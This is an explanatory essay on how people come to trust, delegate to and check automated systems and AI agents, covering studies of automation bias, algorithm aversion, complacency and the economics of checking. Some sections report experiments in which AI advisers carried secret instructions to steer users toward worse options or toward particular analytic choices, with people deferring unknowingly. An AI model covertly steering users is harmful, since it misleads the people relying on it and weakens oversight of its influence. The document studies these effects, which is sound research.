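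Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of the models had the flaw. None of the 11 people who submitted them noticed it, partly because anyone who noticed would probably have fixed the model. But only two of the 20 participants, both data scientists, showed any awareness of the problem when questioned afterwards. Two others had asked AI to check the work, one by having agents criticise each other and one by asking whether the result met all the requirements. Both finished the whole task but missed the flaw.

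Participants who left more decisions to the agent tended to finish more of the task and understand less of the result. Ma and colleagues rated how much control each person kept, and this rating had a rank correlation of −0.59 with completeness and +0.73 with understanding, on a scale from −1 to 1. One designer sent the agent two prompts, submitted a complete notebook and scored zero on the questions about it. Another spent the session asking the agent questions and completed none of the required outputs.

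People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI more were more confident in their output and more satisfied, but their work was no better. This is to be expected when people see no results that could correct their initial opinion.

Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence is weak. Participants who handed the implementation to the agent scored 52% for validity on average, compared with 62% for those who steered it themselves. The scoring may have widened the gap, because graders skipped any item that did not apply. For example, a participant who ran out of time before training a model could not lose marks for label leakage.

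A study of 20 people can show that professionals sometimes produce complete, plausible work without seeing a serious flaw in it, but not how often this happens. In so small a sample, a correlation of −0.59 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.8. The researchers also did not assign participants to delegate more or less. Those who knew less about data science tended to delegate more, so their lack of knowledge may explain some of their poor understanding. Some participants might have both finished the task and understood it if they had had a day instead of half an hour. Ma and colleagues describe the findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

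In a later exercise without AI, the same participants reviewed a prepared analysis that contained deliberate errors. Seventy per cent objected to its stated plan to leave out people who had not adopted the tool under study. Nobody objected when it reported a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. Participants were better at spotting a bad claim than at checking a reasonable-sounding claim against the numbers.

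An adviser can also hide that it is working against the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote an option that the researchers had designed to be worse. These advisers raised the odds of people preferring that option by a factor of roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants still called one of these advisers helpful and 79% the other, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. The ratings fell much less than the quality of the advice. Participants did not have to live with their choices, so their ratings could not reflect any bad results.

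### Results that come late

A lender who approves loans on a model's advice may wait years to learn which borrowers repay. Suppose the lender makes 200 loans a month and defaults take about 18 months to appear. By the time the model's mistakes start to show, the lender has used it for 3,600 loans. If the developers have updated the model in the meantime, the results apply to a version no longer in use. The results may also be hard to interpret, since a borrower who defaults in the third year may have lost a job that was secure when the model assessed the application.

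The first results to arrive can be misleading too. A default can happen at any time, but a lender can be sure of full repayment only at the end of the loan. Defaults are therefore overrepresented among the earliest settled cases, which makes the lending model look worse than it is. Early results make a system that reads medical scans look better than it is. A missed tumour may take years to cause symptoms, so at first nearly every scan the system declares clear looks like a success.

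While operators wait, they have to judge the system in some other way, and they may not do it well. In an online experiment, Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make predictions with the help of a risk assessment, an algorithm that estimates how likely an outcome is. Regardless of how the researchers presented the algorithm, participants could not effectively evaluate its accuracy or their own, and they did not adjust how much they relied on it to match its performance. A lender in the first 18 months has to rely on this kind of judgement, although the experiment did not study delay.

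### Questions with more than one good answer

Some decisions never produce a result that shows whether the advice was right, because experts could reasonably choose either option. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin in October 2026, reports a randomised trial of such decisions. They did the research at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the AI agent in the trial.

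Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates causes and effects, analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for its farms, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to all of them or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Participants had to submit an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

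They had five decisions to make, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Productivity levels, adjusted for other differences | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
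| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

A separate coin flip for each participant and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the participants knew or guessed that coin flips were involved.

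On the four decisions about method, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Herdagdelen and colleagues mainly measured how much more often people chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (86 minus 14). If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, people chose what they would have chosen anyway, which matched the agent's preference half the time.

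KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Many participants may have had no opinion for the agent to change. But those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

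The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference about the recommendation made a 17-point difference, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). However, its randomly assigned preferences on the earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers had not planned this analysis. If the result holds up, an agent can strongly affect a verdict by influencing how people measure things, without arguing for the verdict itself.

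The trial measured deference, meaning how far the agent's preference determined the person's choice. It does not show that the participants made mistakes, because researchers need a right answer to compare with the advice to identify misuse, and here both options were defensible. Deferring could even be sensible, since someone who thinks two methods are about equally good loses little by accepting a well-argued suggestion. The closest test of error was whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The difference was 23 points, which could again be due to chance (p = 0.110).

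The agent improved the work in other respects. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

Deference is a problem because other people may not know about it. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. The participants' justifications for their choices would have done little to correct that assumption, because 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

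People can justify a choice without mentioning the agent and still be honest. They may not think to say where their reasons came from, or they may be unaware that the agent influenced them. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers showed estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

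If experts do not report that an agent influenced them, a reader who sees two teams reach the same conclusion may think they confirmed it independently when both consulted the same agent. Agents have preferences even when nobody assigns them any. In a check of this, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

People probably defer less to an agent in ordinary use than they did in the trial, because the researchers instructed this one to argue for one side. An agent that made the best case for each option, or asked for the user's view first, might have much less influence, and the researchers suggest building agents that do so. The trial also used a single task with invented data. Participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Experience, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence,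 but 50 people may be too few to detect such differences. The researchers registered their analysis plan before most participants started, but after 17 had.

### Results only for delegated tasks

Operators sometimes get prompt, accurate feedback only on the tasks they hand over, so what they learn depends on what they already believed.

Suppose an engineer gives tasks to an AI agent in batches, and delegates a type of task only if she expects the agent to succeed at least 80% of the time. After each batch she updates her estimates sensibly, giving her initial estimate the same weight as ten observed results. She underestimates the agent at database migrations and overestimates it at large code rewrites.

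| Task | Agent's true success rate | Her opening belief | Results she sees | Her later belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database migrations | 95% | 60% | None | 60% |
| Large code rewrites | 60% | 90% | 6 successes in 10 | 75% |

She trusts the rewrites too much at first, but delegating them shows her their failures, and after ten she stops. Her distrust of the migrations can last indefinitely if she never delegates one, just as the bank analysts who never tried their credit system went on distrusting it.

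Bad luck can have the same effect as a mistaken initial belief. Suppose she had expected the agent to succeed at 85% of migrations, and two of the three in her first batch had failed. Her estimate would have dropped to (8.5 + 1) / 13, or 73%, and she would have stopped delegating, although the agent's true success rate was 95%.

Unjustified trust can also last if she keeps a single estimate of the agent's reliability for all types of task. Suppose she starts at 90% and delegates 90 easy tasks, of which 88 succeed, and 10 hard ones, of which 5 succeed. Her estimate is now (9 + 93) / 110, or 93%, because most of the tasks she counted were easy. She applies it to the next hard task even though she saw half of the hard tasks fail. With a separate tally for hard tasks, her estimate for them would be (9 + 5) / 20, or 70%, and she would stop delegating them. If the hard failures were also harder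 to see, as label leakage was, even this separate estimate would be too high.

Selective results can also distort self-confidence. If a user kept the hard tasks and succeeded at 80% of them, while the agent succeeded at 98% of the easy ones, the agent's record would look better than hers. She might then hand over the hard tasks, even though she does them better than the agent.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people's confidence does not fall enough as problems get harder. The paper reports three surveys of students and staff at a German institute of technology. In the last survey, which had 23 participants, accuracy on four mathematical problems fell from 95% on the simplest to 48% on the most complex. On the most complex problem, the share of participants who believed their solution was right was about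 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right.

This fits the idea that trust gained on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, but does not establish it. The researchers had no comparison group and did not vary which results people saw. They asked the question about belief only of people who had used ChatGPT, so the two proportions may describe somewhat different groups. Participants also reported using AI less for complex problems than for difficult ones (48% against 74%), which suggests they made some allowance for its limits.

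To find out whether her distrust of the migrations is justified, the engineer has to let the agent run a few of them against her judgement. She could have it run them on a copy of the database, where she would lose little more than time if one failed.

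## How trust becomes a decision to hand over control

An engineer who knows how often an AI agent succeeds still has to decide which tasks to give it. She may expect it to succeed nine times out of ten but keep the task because she would do it better herself or because a failure would do too much harm. She may also hand a task to an agent she thinks is mediocre because she would do it worse or has no time.

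### Trust against self-confidence

After the pasteurisation experiment on how faults affect trust, Lee studied how operators divided the work between themselves and the plant's three automatic controllers. Their choices followed both their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence. A time-series model using both ratings and each person's standing bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the controllers. Another experiment gave the same result with different faults, and showed that the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

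*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) reports that Lee and Moray (1994) found people tended to use full automatic control when their trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence, and full manual control when the reverse was true. They seldom used a controller for only part of a trial. Their choice also depended on which mode they had been using before, so trust and self-confidence do not explain all the variance. *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review, warns that use is hard to predict because the influences on it interact and individuals differ widely.

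Operators' self-confidence changes with experience, as trust does. In data that Gao and Lee analysed, it fell slightly when faults affected manual control and rose considerably when people took over from a faulty controller. A controller's failure can therefore make operators less likely to rely on it, both by lowering trust and by letting them find out that they can manage without it.

### Why people stay in the mode they are in

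Gao and Lee built a model of this choice. The operator holds a belief about how capable the automation is and another about their own capability, and corrects each belief when new information arrives. Trust then moves part of the way towards the first belief, and self-confidence part of the way towards the second:

trust(t) = (1 − s)·trust(t−1) + s·belief about the automation + noise

self-confidence(t) = (1 − s)·self-confidence(t−1) + s·belief about oneself + noise

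preference(t) = trust(t) − self-confidence(t)

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how fast attitudes change. An operator using automatic control switches to manual when the preference falls below a threshold, −θ, and an operator using manual control switches to automatic when it rises above θ. Between the two thresholds, operators keep their current mode.

Gao and Lee set the switching threshold, θ, at 0.27. Suppose two operators both have trust of 0.7 and self-confidence of 0.6, which makes their preference for automatic control 0.1. If one is using automatic control and the other manual, neither will switch, because 0.1 is below the threshold. An observer would need to know the operators' history, as well as their trust and self-confidence, to predict which type of control each will use.

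The threshold also delays the return to automation after a repair. Suppose a long fault has pushed an operator's preference down to −0.5, and the repaired controller is now better than manual control by 0.5. If s is 0.5 and the operator sees the improvement at once, the preference moves to 0, then 0.25, then 0.375. The operator switches back at the third step, although they already trust the controller more than themselves at the second. The delay is longer if the operator can observe the controller only while it is running, because during manual control their belief about it drifts back towards their original opinion.

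Gao and Lee tested the model against an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials over three days. Most participants used automatic control for all of a trial or none of it. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four experimental conditions. When Gao and Lee removed the threshold, the simulated operators switched modes constantly and the fit in one condition dropped to 6%. With a threshold of 0.7, they never left the mode they first chose, and the fit dropped to 4%.

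These figures show that the model needs some inertia to reproduce what people did. They are weaker evidence that the model would predict how other people will behave, because Gao and Lee chose its settings partly by searching for values that fit the same data. Inertia is also not always a mistake, since changing modes takes effort and can disturb the process. An operator who switched at every small change of opinion would probably run the plant worse.

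### When delegation pays

The model compares the operator with the automation but doesn't include the consequences of an error. According to Gao and Lee, Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman addressed the economic side of the choice in 2000, using statistical decision theory to work out whether a person or a machine should handle a simple failure-detection task.

A basic version of such a comparison needs four quantities. Let qA be the probability that the system makes an error, qH the probability that the person does, L the cost of an error, and w the cost of the effort of doing the task by hand. On average, delegating costs qA·L and doing the task oneself costs qH·L + w. Delegating is cheaper when

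qA·L < qH·L + w

If the system makes no more errors than the person, this always holds, because delegating saves the effort. If the system makes more errors, the condition becomes

L < w / (qA − qH)

Suppose the system errs 2% of the time, the person errs 1% of the time, and the effort costs 1.

| Cost of an error (L) | Average cost of delegating | Average cost of doing it oneself |
|---|---|---|
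| 50 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 11 |

The switch comes at 1 / (0.02 − 0.01), or 100. Someone who lets the system handle small invoices but deals with large contracts herself may therefore have a consistent opinion of it. An observer who saw only the contracts or only the invoices might conclude that she distrusts the system or trusts it completely.

The switching point is very sensitive to the two error rates. If she believed the system erred 1.1% of the time instead of 2%, she would delegate every task where an error costs up to 1,000. Misjudging her own error rate can do just as much harm. If she thinks it is 1% when it is 3%, she will keep every task where an error costs more than 100, although the system would do all of them better. When an error costs 1,000, she will lose 31 on average instead of 20.

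High stakes are a reason to leave a decision to a person only if the person makes fewer errors than the system, which may not be true under stress. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

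The comparison also assumes that an error does the same harm whoever makes it and that averages are a good guide, which is doubtful when losses are irreversible.

### Refusing a better algorithm

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people kept tasks they should have delegated under this rule. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments on how people interact with machines, describes the study. Participants forecast either the success of business school graduates or airline passenger numbers, and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They knew the algorithm had made mistakes, and they were more likely to choose their own forecasts even though the algorithm consistently did better. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. Participants who had not seen the algorithm at work had more confidence in its forecasts than in human ones.

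One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect but know that humans make mistakes, so only a machine's errors contradict their expectations. Chugunova and Sele cite an experiment in which people at first trusted automated aids more than human ones, but preferred the human aids after seeing the machines fail. In another experiment they cite, people had no general preference for human advice, but bad advice reduced their use of an automated adviser more than their use of a human one.

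People do not always expect machines to be perfect. When the human adviser is supposed to be an expert, people may trust the human more than the machine from the start, and a mistake may reduce their trust in the machine no more than it would reduce their trust in the human. People can also tolerate errors in social settings. Chugunova and Sele mention one study in which people preferred a social robot that made mistakes to one that made none.

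Jennifer Logg and colleagues later repeated the airline task and found that people choosing between their own forecast and the algorithm's also sometimes avoided the algorithm because they were overconfident in themselves. Those choosing between the algorithm's forecast and another person's could prefer the algorithm's. In the researchers' other experiments, people guessing someone's weight or predicting a song's popularity gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from humans. The comparison with Dietvorst's study is imperfect because Logg's participants had no information about the algorithm's performance, so they had not seen it fail.

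The two explanations call for different remedies. People who overestimate the algorithm's error rate need to see how rarely it fails, but that evidence may do little for people who underestimate their own error rate and need to see their own record instead. Experts may be especially likely to fall in the second group, since Chugunova and Sele report that they discard automated advice more often than other people do, though some are right to do so.

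Some people refuse algorithms for reasons unrelated to error rates. In one experiment that Chugunova and Sele describe, participants chose a person or an algorithm to do a calculation that determined a third person's earnings. They preferred the person, and even punished others who chose the algorithm. Neither their trust in the algorithm nor its perceived usefulness explained the preference. In other experiments, people resisted a medical AI even when researchers told them that it diagnosed more accurately than a human. Those researchers suggest that patients feared it would overlook what was unusual about their own case.

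### Taking advice but keeping authority

Chugunova and Sele propose that these mixed results depend largely on who has the final say. People accept automated advice, and sometimes follow it too readily, but they resist giving up the decision. In a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use a forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. Resistance to the medical AI disappeared when researchers presented it as supporting a doctor instead of replacing one. When people chose who should make a moral decision, they preferred a doctor advised by a computer system to either the doctor or the system alone.

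Chugunova and Sele offer this as a hypothesis and note that it rests on relatively few of the studies they reviewed. Most of those studies were not designed to test it, and some results do not fit it. For example, workers in the Chinese company Alibaba's warehouses thought an algorithm distributed lists of items to collect more fairly than human managers did, and productivity rose.

Keeping the final say can make economic sense. Suppose the person in the earlier example can review the system's answer with half the effort of doing the task, and catches half of its errors. Her average loss from reviewing, including her effort, is then 0.01·L + 0.5. This is always lower than her loss from doing the task herself, and it is lower than her loss from delegating outright when the loss from an error, L, is more than 50. She should therefore delegate the tasks where an error would do the least harm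 and review the system's answers on the rest. This result depends on her continuing to catch half of the errors.

People can also keep the authority to decide and still lose influence over the outcome. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial, experts made every decision but usually chose the method that the agent favoured. People who would have refused to let the agent decide may have reached much the same result by taking its advice.

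Other people's reactions can also make the best choice for the task different from the best choice for the person making it. Chugunova and Sele report that observers considered doctors less qualified when they delegated decisions to an automated aid, but not when they consulted human colleagues. In another study, observers blamed a doctor less for a bad decision if it followed an automated aid's recommendation. A doctor who cares about reputation therefore has a reason to avoid using the aid, but also a reason to follow its recommendation once it has given one.

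### Experience with AI

If people misjudge machines because they know little about them, experience should improve their judgment. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

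Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it better. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, the chance that a person changed their answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the top.

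The fall at the upper end is less certain than these figures suggest. The model's coefficients imply that 16% is its prediction for a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in the study's summary statistics, the model predicts roughly 19%. Very few people in the sample knew much about AI, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both knowledge questions correctly.

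People who changed their answers were also not necessarily over-relying on the advice. The researchers chose at random whether it was right, so some of those who switched were correcting a mistake. The share of switches that corrected a mistake, instead of introducing one, is more direct evidence. Among participants who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

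The experiment also supports Lee and Moray's finding about self-confidence. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, while those with perfect scores did so 18% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn treat practice scores as a measure of self-confidence, but the scores also measure skill, and a skilled person has good reason to change fewer answers. Learning that the AI had been extensively tested also made a substantial difference, but mainly to people whose general trust in AI was already above the median.

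Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Judging by the trial counts, these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In a model limited to rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

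Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that the cadets were no less averse to algorithms. However, they counted advice as followed only if a person changed their answer. The number of trials suggests that many of the people counted as rejecting advice were already right, and the AI had only confirmed their answer. If so, the two percentages do not measure how often people refused a useful correction.

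Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain why fewer cadets than members of the public followed wrong advice, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, although the gap in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for this. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public survey, and many more of them had studied science or engineering.

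### Supporting weapons without trusting them

People can also support the use of a system they do not trust much. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a survey experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws future generals and admirals. Each officer read about a military technology and rated their trust in it and their support for it from one to five. One group read a baseline description. The other four groups read about an AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight.

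Compared with the baseline, officers' trust was 18.8% lower for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic AI under human oversight. Their support for strategic AI under machine oversight was similarly lower, by 18.3%. But they supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than any of the other three uses, and significantly more than they trusted it.

This difference is between average ratings, so it does not show how many individual officers supported a weapon they distrusted. The officers were also a convenience sample and did not represent the military as a whole. "Without trust" may also be too strong. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports a second experiment at the same colleges in the same month. It had nearly one hundred respondents, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust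 was 0.70 for AI with the highest precision and 0.59 for AI with the lowest. Officers also trusted AI more when humans kept some control and when international rules governed its use.

Lushenko suggests that officers support battlefield AI because they expect it to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, which senior leaders consider essential to defeating a powerful adversary. The same reasoning appears among the public. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) found that Americans supported AI-enabled technologies because they feared missing out, hoped later versions would be more trustworthy, and believed the benefits outweighed the risks. In a Gallup poll covered in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53% if another country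 was working on them.

News of a foreign weapons programme increases the disadvantage of doing without American systems, though it doesn't make those systems more reliable. In the delegation rule, this means a larger w, the disadvantage of keeping the task in human hands. If w rises from 1 to 10 while the error rates stay at 2% for the machine and 1% for the human, the harm per error at which a person should stop delegating rises from 100 to 1,000. An officer could therefore believe that a weapon makes twice as many errors as a human and still support its use. If a rival's officers reason the same way, each side's adoption increases the other's disadvantage from holding back, and both may deploy systems that neither trusts very much.

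## Why checking declines as a system keeps succeeding

Reviewing a system's answers is worthwhile only while it catches errors, and a good record makes careful reviewing harder to keep up. Suppose an engineer reads every command that an AI agent wants to run. In the first week she stops a bad one. Over the next month she reads 2,000 more, all of them harmless. Each still takes a few seconds to read, but she expects less from it each time. She begins to skim, then to answer messages while the agent works and approve commands as they come up. If the agent now tries to delete the wrong folder, she may approve it, because the request looks much like the harmless ones around it, her attention is elsewhere, and she has not had to judge a dangerous command for weeks.

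*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes how the feedback loop between trust and reliance can reduce checking. If nothing goes wrong when people check less, the saved effort rewards them and they check even less, a process that other researchers call "learned carelessness". A failure makes people check again, but when failures are rare, the decline is seldom corrected.

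An operator who checks less can miss a problem because the system raised no alarm (an omission error) or follow the system's advice when it is wrong (a commission error). Researchers call either error automation bias if the operator had evidence available that would have revealed the problem.

### Competition for attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation, forty people tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how often participants noticed them. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten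 minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. Too much faith in the routine therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because monitoring suffered only when other tasks competed for people's attention.

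Some of the participants with constant reliability had a routine that was consistently poor, so a high success rate may not be necessary for complacency. People have less reason to revise their opinion of a system when its reliability is steady than when it keeps changing. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) also concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not eliminate it.

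### Five successes or twenty

If carelessness grows with each success, people should miss more failures after a long run of successes than after a short one. Reichenbach and colleagues tested this with 88 engineering students. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the experiment more fully.

The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and, if the student agreed, carried out the repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond quickly to an icon. Before the experiment, they had spent about four hours learning to find faults without the aid and passed a test. The researchers told them that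 the aid was not perfect and that they should always cross-check it.

Half the students saw the aid make one mistake at the start of the session, and the other half did not. In each half, some students then saw five correct diagnoses and others saw twenty. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed the wrong diagnosis: no earlier failure | Followed the wrong diagnosis: one earlier failure |
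|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing an earlier failure made students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen one followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The number of successes had no significant effect, and among students who had never seen a failure, fewer made the error after twenty successes than after five.

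Their checking did not decline significantly during the session either. Students who saw twenty successes and no early failure looked at 92.0% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, while those who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4%. These results count against the simplest explanation, that people check a little less after each success. They fit better with the idea that people soon settle into a level of checking that depends on whether they have ever seen the system fail.

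However, the longest sessions included only two hours of work with the aid, and the students had just been warned to check everything. With 22 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work.

The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. After about twenty successes, students who had seen the failure had largely regained their trust in the aid, but they were still checking almost everything. Asking them how much they trusted the aid would have revealed little about how carefully they were checking it.

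### Looking without seeing

Eleven of the 88 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened every reading they needed. The other five had opened them all, and the readings contradicted the aid. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of the five could not answer correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, but he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

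Manzey and colleagues had noticed something similar in an earlier experiment with 56 students. Eighteen of the students who worked with an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of the 18 had looked at all the readings needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading, but those who missed it did not slow down.

The researchers call this "looking but not seeing". The evidence comes from very few people, and some of them may have read a gauge correctly and then forgotten the value. But among the 77 students who caught the final error in the larger experiment, all but four could recall every reading they had checked, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main explanation. An employer who counts how many screens an operator opens, or how many approvals an engineer gives, could therefore overestimate how much they check.

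### When checking less makes sense

Checking less is not always a mistake. An operator who inspected every output of a nearly perfect system could waste most of the day. A check pays when its cost is below the chance of a failure times the loss that the check would prevent. Since people do not catch every failure they look at, the rule needs four quantities: the cost of the check (c), the chance of a failure (p), the chance that the check catches it (d) and the loss from an uncaught failure (L). Checking pays when

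c < p·d·L

Suppose reading one of the agent's commands takes 20 cents' worth of the engineer's time. She would recognise half of all harmful commands, and each one she missed would cost $2,000 to fix.

| Share of commands that are harmful | Average loss prevented by reading one | Does reading pay at 20 cents? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10.00 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.00 | Yes |
| 1 in 5,000 | $0.20 | Break-even |
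| 1 in 50,000 | $0.02 | No |

She can stop reading commands without being complacent if one in 50,000 is harmful, but she should keep reading if one in 1,000 is, even though the agent is then right 99.9% of the time. The threshold also depends on what the command could do. If a mistake could destroy a database worth $200,000, reading is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above one in 500,000. She might sensibly ignore nearly everything the agent does in a test folder but read every command that touches customer records.

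Complacency means checking less than this rule recommends, so a decline in checking does not prove complacency, and researchers need a standard to compare it with. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) used a standard based on Neville Moray's work. They listed the readings an operator should look at to verify each diagnosis and found that participants opened about 60% of them on average. Their standard ignores the time and effort that looking takes, which was reasonable in a laboratory where participants had been told to cross-check. In a busy control room, the same standard could class operators as complacent when they were sensibly skipping some checks.

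Some of the students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment were quite good at choosing which checks to drop. Over time they opened fewer readings that were merely useful, but they still opened more than 90% of those they needed. The exception was complex faults, where they had to adjust the system and watch its response to verify the diagnosis. Students whose aid also carried out the repairs tended to skip these adjustments. As the rule would predict, they skipped the checks that took the most effort, but those checks were for the faults that were hardest to diagnose.

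The rule also leaves out what a check reveals about later cases. The engineer does not know the true chance of failure, and it can change when the developers update the agent. Suppose an update raises the share of harmful commands from one in 50,000 to one in 50. If she has stopped reading commands, she will find out only when harm becomes visible. If she reads one command in twenty, chosen at random, she will catch her first harmful one after about 2,000 commands on average. By then the agent will have issued about 40 harmful commands. Sparse checking is slow to detect the change, but it costs only one cent per command and can be worth doing even when no single reading is expected to save as much as it costs.

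### If developers respond to trust

In these examples, the system behaves the same whether or not people are watching it. Companies that build AI, however, might change their behavior when people stop watching. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models trust as reduced checking in a repeated game between users and developers. Developers provide either safe AI, which costs more to build, or unsafe AI, which may bring a penalty. Users can adopt the AI every time without checking it, never adopt it, or check it and stop using it if they find it unsafe. They can also check every round at first and then, after a set number of safe rounds in a row, check only occasionally.

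The last strategy requires far fewer checks than constant checking. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, each check reduces the user's payoff by 1, and a user checks the first ten rounds and then 10% of the rest. The average loss is (10 + 9) / 100, or 0.19 per round. A user who never checks avoids this loss and does slightly better still, as long as the developer is safe. Since people in the model copy whoever is doing well, safe AI can encourage users to give up checking.

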